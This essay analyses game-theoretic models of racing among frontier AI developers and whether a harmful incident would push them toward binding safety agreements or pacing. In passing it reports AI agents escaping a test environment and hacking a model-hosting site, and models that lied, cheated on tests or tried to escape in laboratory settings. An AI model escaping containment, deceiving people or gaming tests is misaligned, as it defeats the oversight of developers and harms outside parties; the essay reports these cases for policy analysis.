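# Competitive pressure among AI developers after a harmful incident, and the prospects for binding safety agreements

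## Why rival developers cut corners, and what a harmful incident could change

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems, or ones close to them. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers compete with them, often with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of these developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, and several of their leaders say publicly that such a system could escape human control. They are also in a race, where the rewards for being ahead are large enough to tempt each developer to trade safety for speed. If one of their systems did serious damage, its developer might become more careful, but it would still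 have the same rivals and investors and might still benefit from rushing.

### Why speed pays

The rewards for developing artificial general intelligence first are large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, lists influence over standards, access to new markets and, for states, strategic and military advantage. It cites estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Investors have already bet on such returns. Roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from the summer of 2026.

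A careful developer tests a system for longer before release and devotes staff and computing power to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. It adds that a race would probably shorten the time left for alignment research and draw money away from it, and could encourage programmers to loosen the restraints on their systems.

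An executive can see all this and still be unable to slow down. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that if a chief executive held back the next model until someone had solved the control problem, the company would lose its business, the investors would fire the executive, and "no good would come of it." More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar point in a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure."

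People inside these companies disagree about whom to blame. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but still believed that Anthropic was "trying its best," which could be true even if Coxon's accusation is also right.

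### Harmful incidents and warning shots

A harmful incident is an event in which an AI system causes real damage without ending the competition for every developer. Other definitions are wider. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites a finding by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, that regulations and incident databases disagree on whether near misses count and whether actual harm is required. Actual damage matters to developers' incentives because it gives courts, customers and regulators something to act on. The July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fits the narrower definition.

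A warning shot is a harmful incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. Many harmful incidents would not qualify. For example, a chatbot giving thousands of people bad medical advice would be poor evidence on whether a later system would escape its developers' control.

### A race between two firms

A simple example with two firms illustrates the pull toward speed. Each firm chooses to be careful or fast without knowing what the other will choose. Each earns 3 if both are careful but only 2 if both are fast, since neither gains a lead and both have skimped on safety. If only one firm is fast, it earns 4 and its careful rival earns 1.

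Suppose a firm earns 4 from speed and 3 from care if its rival is careful, and 2 from speed and 1 from care if its rival is fast. Speed is better by 1 either way, so both firms choose it and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting (here, by going fast) whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, and cautions that only the order of the payoffs in such games deserves much weight. The thresholds below also depend on the numbers chosen.

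The model can include the danger of speed by subtracting an amount h from both firms' earnings whenever at least one is fast. This shared harm falls on all developers alike, whoever caused it. Two careful firms still earn 3 each. A lone fast firm earns 4 − h and its careful rival 1 − h, while two fast firms earn 2 − h each. Against a careful rival, care is now the better reply if h exceeds 1, because 3 is then more than 4 − h. Against a fast rival, a firm earns 1 − h from care and 2 − h from speed, so speed is better by 1 however large h is, because the careful firm suffers the harm anyway and also loses the market.

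When h is above 1, the firms are playing an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each prefers restraint if it is confident the other will hold back too. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both firms are careful and one where both move fast, because in either case neither firm gains by changing course alone. Firms that were already racing when they learned of the harm may therefore carry on.

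A firm does better by being careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful, q, is greater than 1/h, where h is the shared harm. That probability must be above 50 percent when h is 2, but only above 10 percent when h is 10. Greater harm therefore makes restraint easier to reach, but a firm that is certain its rival will rush will still race, however great the harm.

Abraham and colleagues find the same pattern for two countries. In their model, a country that accelerates is more likely to reach AGI first, but both countries lose c if either accelerates. Mutual restraint becomes stable once c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the payoff for coming first, B is the payoff for coming second, and x is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one. If A is 10, B is 2, and x is one quarter, the threshold is 2. Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium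 above the threshold.

A private penalty is a cost that falls only on the careless developer, such as damages, a fine or lost customers. If a private penalty of p replaces the shared harm, a lone fast firm earns 4 − p while its careful rival still earns 1, and two fast firms earn 2 − p each. A firm then earns more by being careful against a careful rival if 3 is more than 4 − p, and against a fast rival if 1 is more than 2 − p. Both conditions hold when p exceeds 1, so a firm no longer has to guess what its rival is doing to know that care is the better choice.

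Here is what one firm earns in each version, with h and p both set at 2:

| The firm | Its rival | Original game | Shared harm | Private penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast | Careful | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Careful | Fast | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Fast | Fast | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The result for shared harm depends heavily on the assumption that a second fast firm adds no danger. Suppose instead that each fast firm causes its own harm, so that both lose 2h when both race. A firm facing a fast rival then compares 1 − h with 2 − 2h, and care is the better choice there too once h exceeds 1. Abraham and colleagues list a similar change among those that would alter their game. Which version fits AI probably depends on the kind of accident. One escaped system might be enough for a catastrophe, whereas ordinary breaches and misuse add up as more firms become careless. The size of the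 loss also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, the leading firm can have reason to pause on its own.

### What an incident can change

An incident can act on this game through beliefs about danger, payoffs, rules, and trust between rivals.

Firms' beliefs matter because h is an expected loss, the size of the damage multiplied by its probability. Suppose each firm would lose 20 in a disaster, and both put its chance at 2 percent. Then h is 0.4, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If an accident persuades them that the chance is 10 percent, h becomes 2 and they are in an assurance game, even though the technology has not changed. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates a similar threshold for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If losing control of it is nine times as bad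 as winning is good, the game changes at a 10 percent chance of losing control. Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both given figures of 10 percent or more. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise describe the contest between states as a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better strategy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that an accident would teach that lesson. Their online supplement *Will there be warning shots?* points out that AI models had already lied, cheated on tests and, in laboratory settings, tried to escape, and that the world responded with "a collective shrug." They expect any larger disaster to mislead people. They reason that a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake and leave humanity time to respond, so a disaster that people survive will almost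 certainly come from a weaker system. Onlookers can then blame something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, the labs might argue that they had to hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model past its safeguards, the labs might argue that a smarter model would have noticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could learn much from a harmful incident. After the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers have no comparable way to diagnose a model, and mostly retrain it until the bad behavior becomes rare. Alarm also doesn't guarantee a sensible policy. The COVID pandemic did not end research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak remained a possible origin. The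 attacks of September 11, 2001 led the United States to overthrow the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them, because some American officials already wanted to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning of this kind helps only those who have prepared to use it.

The argument that a survivable disaster will come from a weaker system is hard to refute when it is applied to beliefs about superintelligence. It has less force against the other ways an incident could lead to change, since a court can make a careless developer pay damages without taking a view on superintelligence. The description of the response as a shrug also dates from August 2025. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace of development by September 2026, though endorsing a slower pace is far from keeping to one.

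An incident can also change payoffs directly. Customers may leave the firm responsible, which penalizes only that firm, or the public may turn against the whole industry. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents might cause a backlash that shrinks the advantage of coming first. In the two-firm example, a backlash that cut what a fast firm earns against a careful rival from 4 to 2.5 would make it better for a firm to be careful when its rival is careful. It would not give a firm a reason to be careful if its rival was already fast, unless it also cut what two fast firms earn.

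A legislature can make careless developers pay for part of the shared harm that they would not bear in the market. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that developers put down a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. But a national law may not apply to foreign competitors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

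An incident may well lower q, a firm's trust in its rival in the assurance game. Firms are suspicious of evidence of danger from a competitor, who would gain if they slowed down. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two labs each hold private evidence of risk, and even compelling warnings can fail to produce joint action. An incident may also increase both fear and distrust. Suppose an accident doubles h from 2 to 4, so that the confidence in its rival that a firm needs to choose caution falls from 50 percent to 25. If the accident also exposes the rival as reckless, and the firm's confidence drops from 60 percent to 20, the firm will switch from caution to racing.

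### What people expect to happen

According to Tan, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took the hopeful view in 2019 that a limited disaster would bring global cooperation and put safety ahead of haste. Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that an AI company's chief executive had privately expressed a grimmer version, calling a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" the best case "because that would get governments to regulate." The remark is secondhand and the executive is unnamed. The executive seems to expect a disaster to bring regulation, but not to frighten developers into restraining themselves.

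Tan expects an incident to change little, because the winner would still take nearly everything and a catastrophe would still harm leader and follower alike. That harm therefore cancels out when a developer decides whether to go first, much as h did against a fast rival. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Martin also judges that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, even after the incidents of 2026.

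An incident might speed up the race. The Soviet satellite Sputnik sped up American rocketry in 1957, and Yudkowsky and Soares imagine labs speeding up AI as they hurry to build defenses against the last disaster. Tan gives a formal reason to expect this when each developer believes itself safer than its rivals. Such a developer sees leading as a way to protect everyone, so the more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to be first. In the two-firm example, suppose a firm facing a fast rival thinks that racing too would cut the expected harm by a quarter. Speed is then better for the firm than care by 1 + h/4, a gap that widens as the danger grows. When h is 4, the gap is 2, so a private penalty of 1.5, which would have ended the race in the original game, is no longer enough.

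## Models in which a disaster leaves the race in place

The formal study of AI races largely began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level alone then determines the risk of disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

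A team earns 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team earns 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win, but it adds danger only if that team wins. Each of n evenly matched teams wins one time in n, so a team with more rivals risks less by cutting safety. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 (the teams are fully hostile), and no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still run a 60 percent risk. Information about capabilities increases the danger. When two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent,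 because a leader with a rival close behind takes more chances to stay ahead.

A disaster in this model is always worth 0, and it can't be worse than losing to the most hated rival. The model therefore can't show what would happen if an accident made the teams fear a disaster more. Abraham and colleagues also object that it leaves out the incentives behind the players' investment decisions. Tan's model, which predicted that an incident would change little, puts no limit on how bad a disaster can be.

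### How the cost of a disaster cancels out

Tan has two developers racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI, I is what the leader spends to deploy it, and S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. The AGI is aligned with probability π. If it is not, each developer loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
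- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer is indifferent between the two roles when these amounts are equal. Both include the expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, which cancels to leave (1 − 2S)πV = I. A developer therefore prefers to lead when V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], which Tan calls the preemption threshold. The threshold does not depend on D because a developer that stays behind suffers the disaster anyway.

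Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of alignment is 80 percent, the winner takes everything (S = 0), and each developer would lose 100 in a disaster. The preemption threshold is 12.5. If AGI is worth 20, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20. Both expect to lose, but the leader expects to lose 6 less. Now suppose a warning shot convinces them that each would lose 200 in a disaster. The leader then expects −34 and the follower −40, so leading is still better by 6.

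A developer without a rival would deploy only if it expected a profit, which in the first case means waiting until AGI is worth 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", competing developers deploy even though they expect a loss. A worse disaster widens this region because it raises the value at which a lone developer would deploy but doesn't change the value at which competing developers do. A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait even longer than a lone developer.

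| Who decides | Deploys once V exceeds (D = 100) | Deploys once V exceeds (D = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with a rival | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A developer without a rival | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| A planner for both | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, a state that did not attack could expect to stay safe as long as its threat to retaliate was credible, so the damage from war counted only against attacking. With the numbers above, the threshold for a first strike would be 37.5, and it would be higher for a more destructive war. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same contrast for general readers and describes a change from a stalemate to a sprint.

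### When fear speeds up the race

If the cancellation effect holds, a warning shot will leave the race as it was. In Tan's model, the race speeds up when each developer thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, because the disaster terms then no longer cancel. Leading carries what Tan calls a saviour premium, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of alignment.

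A developer in the example might give its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's a 75 percent chance. With D at 100, the premium is 5 and the preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If a warning shot then raises D to 200, the threshold falls to zero, and the developer would deploy an AGI with no commercial value to keep its rival from deploying first. Both developers can believe that their own AGI is more likely to be aligned, though at most one can be right. Tan sees this kind of thinking in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

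The saviour premium depends on the first AGI preventing rivals from deploying a second. If a rival could still deploy its system a few months later, a developer that rushed would add to the rival's risk without removing any. This is a reason to doubt the premium when several companies release comparable models within weeks of one another. The premium is more plausible if the first system is powerful enough to give its owner control over what others build.

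### Rules that would break the result

Since shared harm cancels, Tan looks for costs and benefits that fall on the two developers differently. One is a deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying without an independent safety certificate. This penalty is private, so it lowers the leader's payoff but not the follower's. In the example, a penalty of 100 raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, the level at which a developer without a rival would deploy. A penalty of 200 raises it to 62.5, the planner's level. Tan finds that, in general, reaching the planner's level requires a penalty of twice each developer's loss from a disaster, because the planner counts the losses of both.

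Tan accepts that no company could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe. The rule is more useful for disasters that people survive, where D is finite and courts still exist. In Tan's equations, the leader loses the deposit only if its AGI turns out to be misaligned, but under the proposed scheme it loses the deposit for any uncertified launch, whatever happens afterwards. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 40 has the same effect in the example as a penalty of 200 that applies one time in five. The sum would still be enormous for a global catastrophe, but the requirement would be easier to meet than under Tan's rule.

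The other remedy is a windfall clause, an idea Tan borrows, under which the winner would pass part of its extraordinary profits to others. If the follower receives 25 percent of the value in the example, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 25. At 40 percent the threshold reaches the planner's level, and at 50 percent neither developer has any reason to go first. A more destructive AGI requires a larger share, about 44 percent when D is 200. Tan would use both remedies together, because a developer might consider even a very large deposit worth paying for total dominance.

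On this account, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to get such rules adopted. Tan's examples are a market crash set off by a trading agent, a power cut to hospitals, and a new pathogen made with an open model. None of these would by itself make finishing second in the race more attractive.

### Where the cancellation fails

Tan compares leading with following, which assumes that at least one developer deploys, but both could also wait. When AGI is worth 20 in the example, two developers that both wait earn nothing and lose nothing. A developer that expected its rival to wait would prefer that zero to the −14 it would expect from deploying. While AGI is worth 20, mutual restraint is therefore as stable as it was in the two-firm assurance game. D also matters again, because a larger disaster makes deploying even less attractive when the rival waits. D cancels out only for a developer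 that believes its rival is about to deploy.

Tan makes a related point about verification. A developer that could confirm its rival was years from a working system could ignore the race and weigh its own risks. But near the end of the race, the same information could be dangerous, because a developer that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unfinished system. Armstrong and colleagues' result about information suggests a similar worry.

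The assumption that a disaster would harm both developers equally is weaker still. Suppose the leader would lose 100 in a disaster but the follower only 60. With AGI worth 20, the leader still expects −14, while the follower now expects −12, so it is better to follow. If a warning shot doubles both losses, following is better by 10, and fear of a disaster slows the race, as one would ordinarily expect. Human extinction would harm both developers equally, but most accidents that people survive would hurt the developer responsible more, because it would face the lawsuits and lose the customers. The model therefore fits worst the kind of event that could serve as a warning shot. Unequal losses can also speed up the race. If the follower would lose 140, perhaps because it could not shut down its rival's system, a more frightening disaster would make both developers keener to lead. Tan leaves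 unequal losses to future research.

The model also treats what people learn from an accident as a change in D. An accident could just as easily teach them that alignment is harder than they thought. The leader collects the prize only if its AGI is aligned, so π doesn't cancel. If the perceived chance of alignment fell from 80 to 50 percent, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, and a developer whose AGI was worth 18 would wait. The effect is small when the prize is very large. If AGI were worth 1,000 and cost 10 to deploy, a developer would still want to lead unless the perceived chance of alignment fell below 1 percent.

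*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race toward superintelligence, at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The disaster term also affects the choice in this model, because a state with a big enough lead may win safely even if it pauses, so its decision changes the odds of disaster for everyone. If that state fears a catastrophe enough, pausing is its best choice even against a rival that keeps racing. Less fear is needed when the winner's advantage is smaller. Roussel and colleagues attribute part of the difference from the 2013 model to the fact that theirs allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing to a rival.

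Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, drop the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. In their model, two firms each choose whether to deploy an AI system now or wait one period. A firm that deploys first gets a larger market share, but its rival can still enter later. An unsafe system harms the public, and the firm responsible pays for part of the harm. A firm that waits can run tests, which are sometimes wrong, and can learn from what happens to its rival.

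In this model, both firms may deploy too early when the probability of an unsafe system is fairly low. As the probability rises, each firm begins to hold back in the hope that the other will deploy first and reveal whether the technology is safe, and too few may deploy. When the probability is high enough, neither firm deploys early, with or without competition. A larger advantage from going first makes a rush more likely. So does greater similarity between the two technologies, because a firm whose own system is safe then has more reason to expect its competitor's to be safe. Some rushes happen only because each firm expects the other to rush.

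Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can prevent any further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system after one period. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much less so for a system that has copied itself onto other people's computers. Tan's assumptions suit the second case better, though even there the cancellation occurs only if a rival will deploy regardless.

### More firms, less safety

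Tan derives this result for two developers and expects it to hold with more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects the race. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach at the University of Chicago and Polborn at Vanderbilt University. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. Firms believe that coming first is enormously valuable, and doom would harm all of them.

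The main result is that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, each spends a larger fraction of its share on speed and a smaller fraction on safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. The reason is probably similar to one in the 2013 model, where a team with more rivals had less reason to worry about its own carelessness because it was less likely to win.

A firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

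A made-up example shows how firms can keep racing after a disaster. Suppose five firms are equally likely to win the race to AGI, and there is an even chance that AGI goes well. If it does, the winner gets 100. If it doesn't, every firm loses 120. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect 50 − 60 = −10, so all five would be better off without AGI. But a firm that races expects one fifth of 50, minus 60, which is −50, while a firm that drops out as the others continue expects −60. If a recent accident had made the firms this pessimistic, they would all regret the race, but none would leave it.

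The example assumes that one firm's leaving does not change the risk of doom. If leaving cut that risk from 50 to 40 percent, the firm's expected payoff from leaving would be −48, and it would prefer to leave. Leaving might well have that effect when there are only a few serious competitors, since the model's main result is that risk is lower with fewer competitors.

Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. They can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of the money on precautions, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A government that responded to an accident by restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with two or three developers and reduce it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors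 and then supporting those that remain.

The firms in this model respond more to one another than Tan's developers do. If one firm can convince its competitors that it is committed to a slower and safer approach, which is the difficult part, they slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. A cautious government project can have the same effect. This gives executives a selfish reason to ask for regulation while spending heavily on AI, because rules that bind every firm reduce the pressure to keep up.

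The weakest part of the main result is the assumption that developers share a fixed pool of resources. A new AI company usually brings its own investors and buys its own chips, so it adds to the industry's resources instead of dividing them, which combines the effects of more money and more competition. The assumption is more realistic when chips are scarce or when a company breaks up. If lawsuits after an accident put the careless firm out of business and its staff and chips went to the remaining developers, the model implies that those developers would become more careful. The benefit would disappear if a new company soon replaced the failed one.

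### Warnings that a rival doesn't believe

Developers may also have to decide whether to believe a competitor's warning, because a lab often learns about a danger from private tests. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, recalls Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing."

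*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* explains why a lab might doubt its rival's warning. Each of the two labs in the model decides whether to undertake a safety project that would slow it down, and whether to show the other its private evidence of risk. Since each lab benefits when the other slows down, the lab that receives the evidence has to allow for exaggeration.

A lab may carry on despite a rival's warning if it suspects the rival would issue a false one to gain an advantage. Suppose the lab puts the chance of serious danger at 20 percent and would stop if its estimate rose above 50 percent. If it believes its rival would issue a warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not, a warning should raise its estimate to 69 percent, and it stops. If it suspects the rival would issue a warning 60 percent of the time even when there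 is no danger, the same warning raises its estimate only to 27 percent, and it carries on.

The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after the conditions that put it there have changed, as iron stays magnetized after the magnet is removed. Each lab fears losing its position in the race, so it sets the level of risk that would make it act too high for any warning to reach. Each lab's refusal to act also gives the other a reason not to act, which makes the trap hard to leave.

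In the second result, a lab tries to get around this problem by making its warning more alarming, for example by running ten tests and publishing only the three worst results. A rival that knows the lab chose what to publish will discount those results and may also trust later evidence less. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A lab that is far ahead may therefore have trouble being believed, because it may discover a danger long before anyone else can reproduce it.

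The labs' suspicion depends on the evidence being private and coming from a competitor. An accident that harmed a third party is harder to dismiss as marketing, and outside investigators can establish what happened. A rival could still argue that the accident showed only that one company was careless. The trap therefore seems more likely to delay action before an accident than to prevent all action after one.

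### Warnings that a rival does believe

In Ding's model, a lab's warning can speed up the race even when it comes with proof that the danger is real. Software defenders use the warning to protect themselves. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival that believes the warning also learns that the lab is probably ahead.

In Ding's worked example, a rival gains 10 by speeding up if the other lab has made an advance and nothing if it has not. Speeding up also subtracts 3 from the rival's payoff, and the added risk subtracts another 3 if the danger is real. Before any warning, the rival puts the chance of an advance at 22 percent and the chance of danger at 20 percent, so it expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up. Among labs with dangerous findings, however, 70 percent have made an advance. If every such lab had to publish its findings, a rival that saw a warning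 would expect to gain 7 − 6 = 1 by speeding up, so confirming the danger would make speeding up worthwhile.

When labs can choose whether to publish, an advanced lab keeps quiet more often because it has more to lose from a rival's pursuit. In one version of the example, 18 percent of advanced labs with dangerous findings issue a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival knows this and speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. The defenders' work lowers the risk of an accident slightly more than the rival's haste raises it, for a net fall of 0.024 percentage points. If a regulator pays labs more to report, warnings become more common, but the rival speeds up after every one and the risk rises by 0.077 percentage points. Adding a confidential channel to the first version instead reduces pursuit after a public warning to 8 percent and makes the fall in risk more than six times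 as large.

Ding proves that when a lab gets no outside reward for reporting, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because a lab that stood to suffer from an accident would stay silent if it expected the rival's reaction to do more harm than the defenders could prevent. The proof holds however small the lab's own loss would be, but it assumes a single accident that threatens both labs. It fails if a warning protects the lab's own customers while the resulting race endangers other people. The result that a warning leads the rival to pursue the advanced lab also depends on the rival still being able to catch up. If the lead were too great to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival.

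Some evidence suggests that developers respond to signs of a rival's progress. OpenAI said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumors were about a success and included no warning, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's disclosure in April changed OpenAI's plans.

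A public accident resembles the case where every lab has to publish, because the developer can't keep it secret. In Ding's example, the rival would then speed up every time, and the added speed would create more risk than the defenders removed. That outcome depends on what the accident reveals about the developer. An AI agent that breaks out of a well-guarded test environment shows that its developer has built something powerful, while one that escapes from a poorly secured environment may show only that the developer was careless.

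## Models in which rivals hold back out of self-interest

In Tan's model, developers race because each expects the other to deploy regardless. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University drop that assumption in their September 2026 paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any moment. The firms care only about profit and no government intervenes, yet under some conditions both slow down so that safety work can keep up. Amodei had publicly argued for this approach, called pacing, earlier that month.

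### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can't happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, disaster can happen at any time, at a hazard rate that never falls and usually rises as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the systems firms have already built remain unsafe until the threshold catches up.

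A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α is greater than β. Progress by one firm therefore hurts the other, but both earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r and ignore harm to anyone else. If they cared about that harm, pacing would be easier to sustain.

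Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both move at the speed of safety, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Pacing together therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, which is more, because its rival keeps taking business from it. What the firms do depends on how these costs compare with λ, the hazard of racing. (If the hazard changes along the way, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

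- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

The paper's worked example has no specified unit of time, but it is easier to follow if one unit is ten years. α is then 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, r is 30 percent, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The two cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. They would fall to 1 and 2 percent if safety advanced at nine tenths of the maximum speed, so faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

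### The pacing profile

The pacing profile sets each firm's action based on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. A firm that is behind always races, which shortens the leader's wait and adds no danger, because danger depends only on the frontier. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, which earns more profit but adds risk, and then pause until its rival or the threshold catches up. In some positions the leader's best choice is to pause immediately, and in others it never pauses. If the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then move at its speed. If they are level and above it, they pause together until the threshold catches up, unless the threshold is too far behind.

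In the example, racing carries a hazard equivalent to a constant 9 percent a year, between the two cutoffs. Measured in years of full-speed development, the leader starts at 2, exactly on the threshold, and the follower starts at 1. The leader moves at half speed and the follower races, so both reach 3 after two years. From then on, both move at half speed and face no danger.

On this path the leader gives up its lead, which is worthwhile only if the follower also holds back after catching up. If the leader raced from the start, its future would be worth 3.45 years of its current profit, after allowing for discounting and the risk of disaster. If it slows down, the two years of waiting are worth 1.50 years of profit. Pacing together afterwards adds 2.20, for a total of 3.70, so slowing down is better. If the follower kept racing after it drew level, the later period would add only 1.89, for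 a total of 3.40, and the leader would do better to race from the start.

Restraint also has to come early. If the hazard is a constant 9 percent whenever the frontier is above the threshold, firms that are level with each other will pause only if safety needs less than about 15 months to catch up. If it needs longer, they race, because pausing would expose them to the danger for too long without any growth to compensate.

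### How the threat of racing sustains restraint

Firms can also base their plans on what has happened so far. A set of plans is a subgame perfect equilibrium if no firm could gain by departing from its plan in any situation that might arise, including situations the plans are meant to prevent. This rules out threats that a firm would not want to carry out.

Under one such plan, called a grim trigger, each firm paces until either one races, and then both race forever. In the example, a firm that keeps pacing expects 4.0 years of profit, and a firm that breaks away expects 3.45, because its rival starts racing at once. The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best response to a rival that will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in this case, permanent pacing is possible exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much to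 each firm as racing together, at every level of capability they will pass through. Their proof covers a much wider range of profit functions than the one in the example.

Cooperation that suits the firms can expose the public to more danger than pacing would. If both firms are patient enough, they can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing, with each tolerating the other's risky turn because its own will come.

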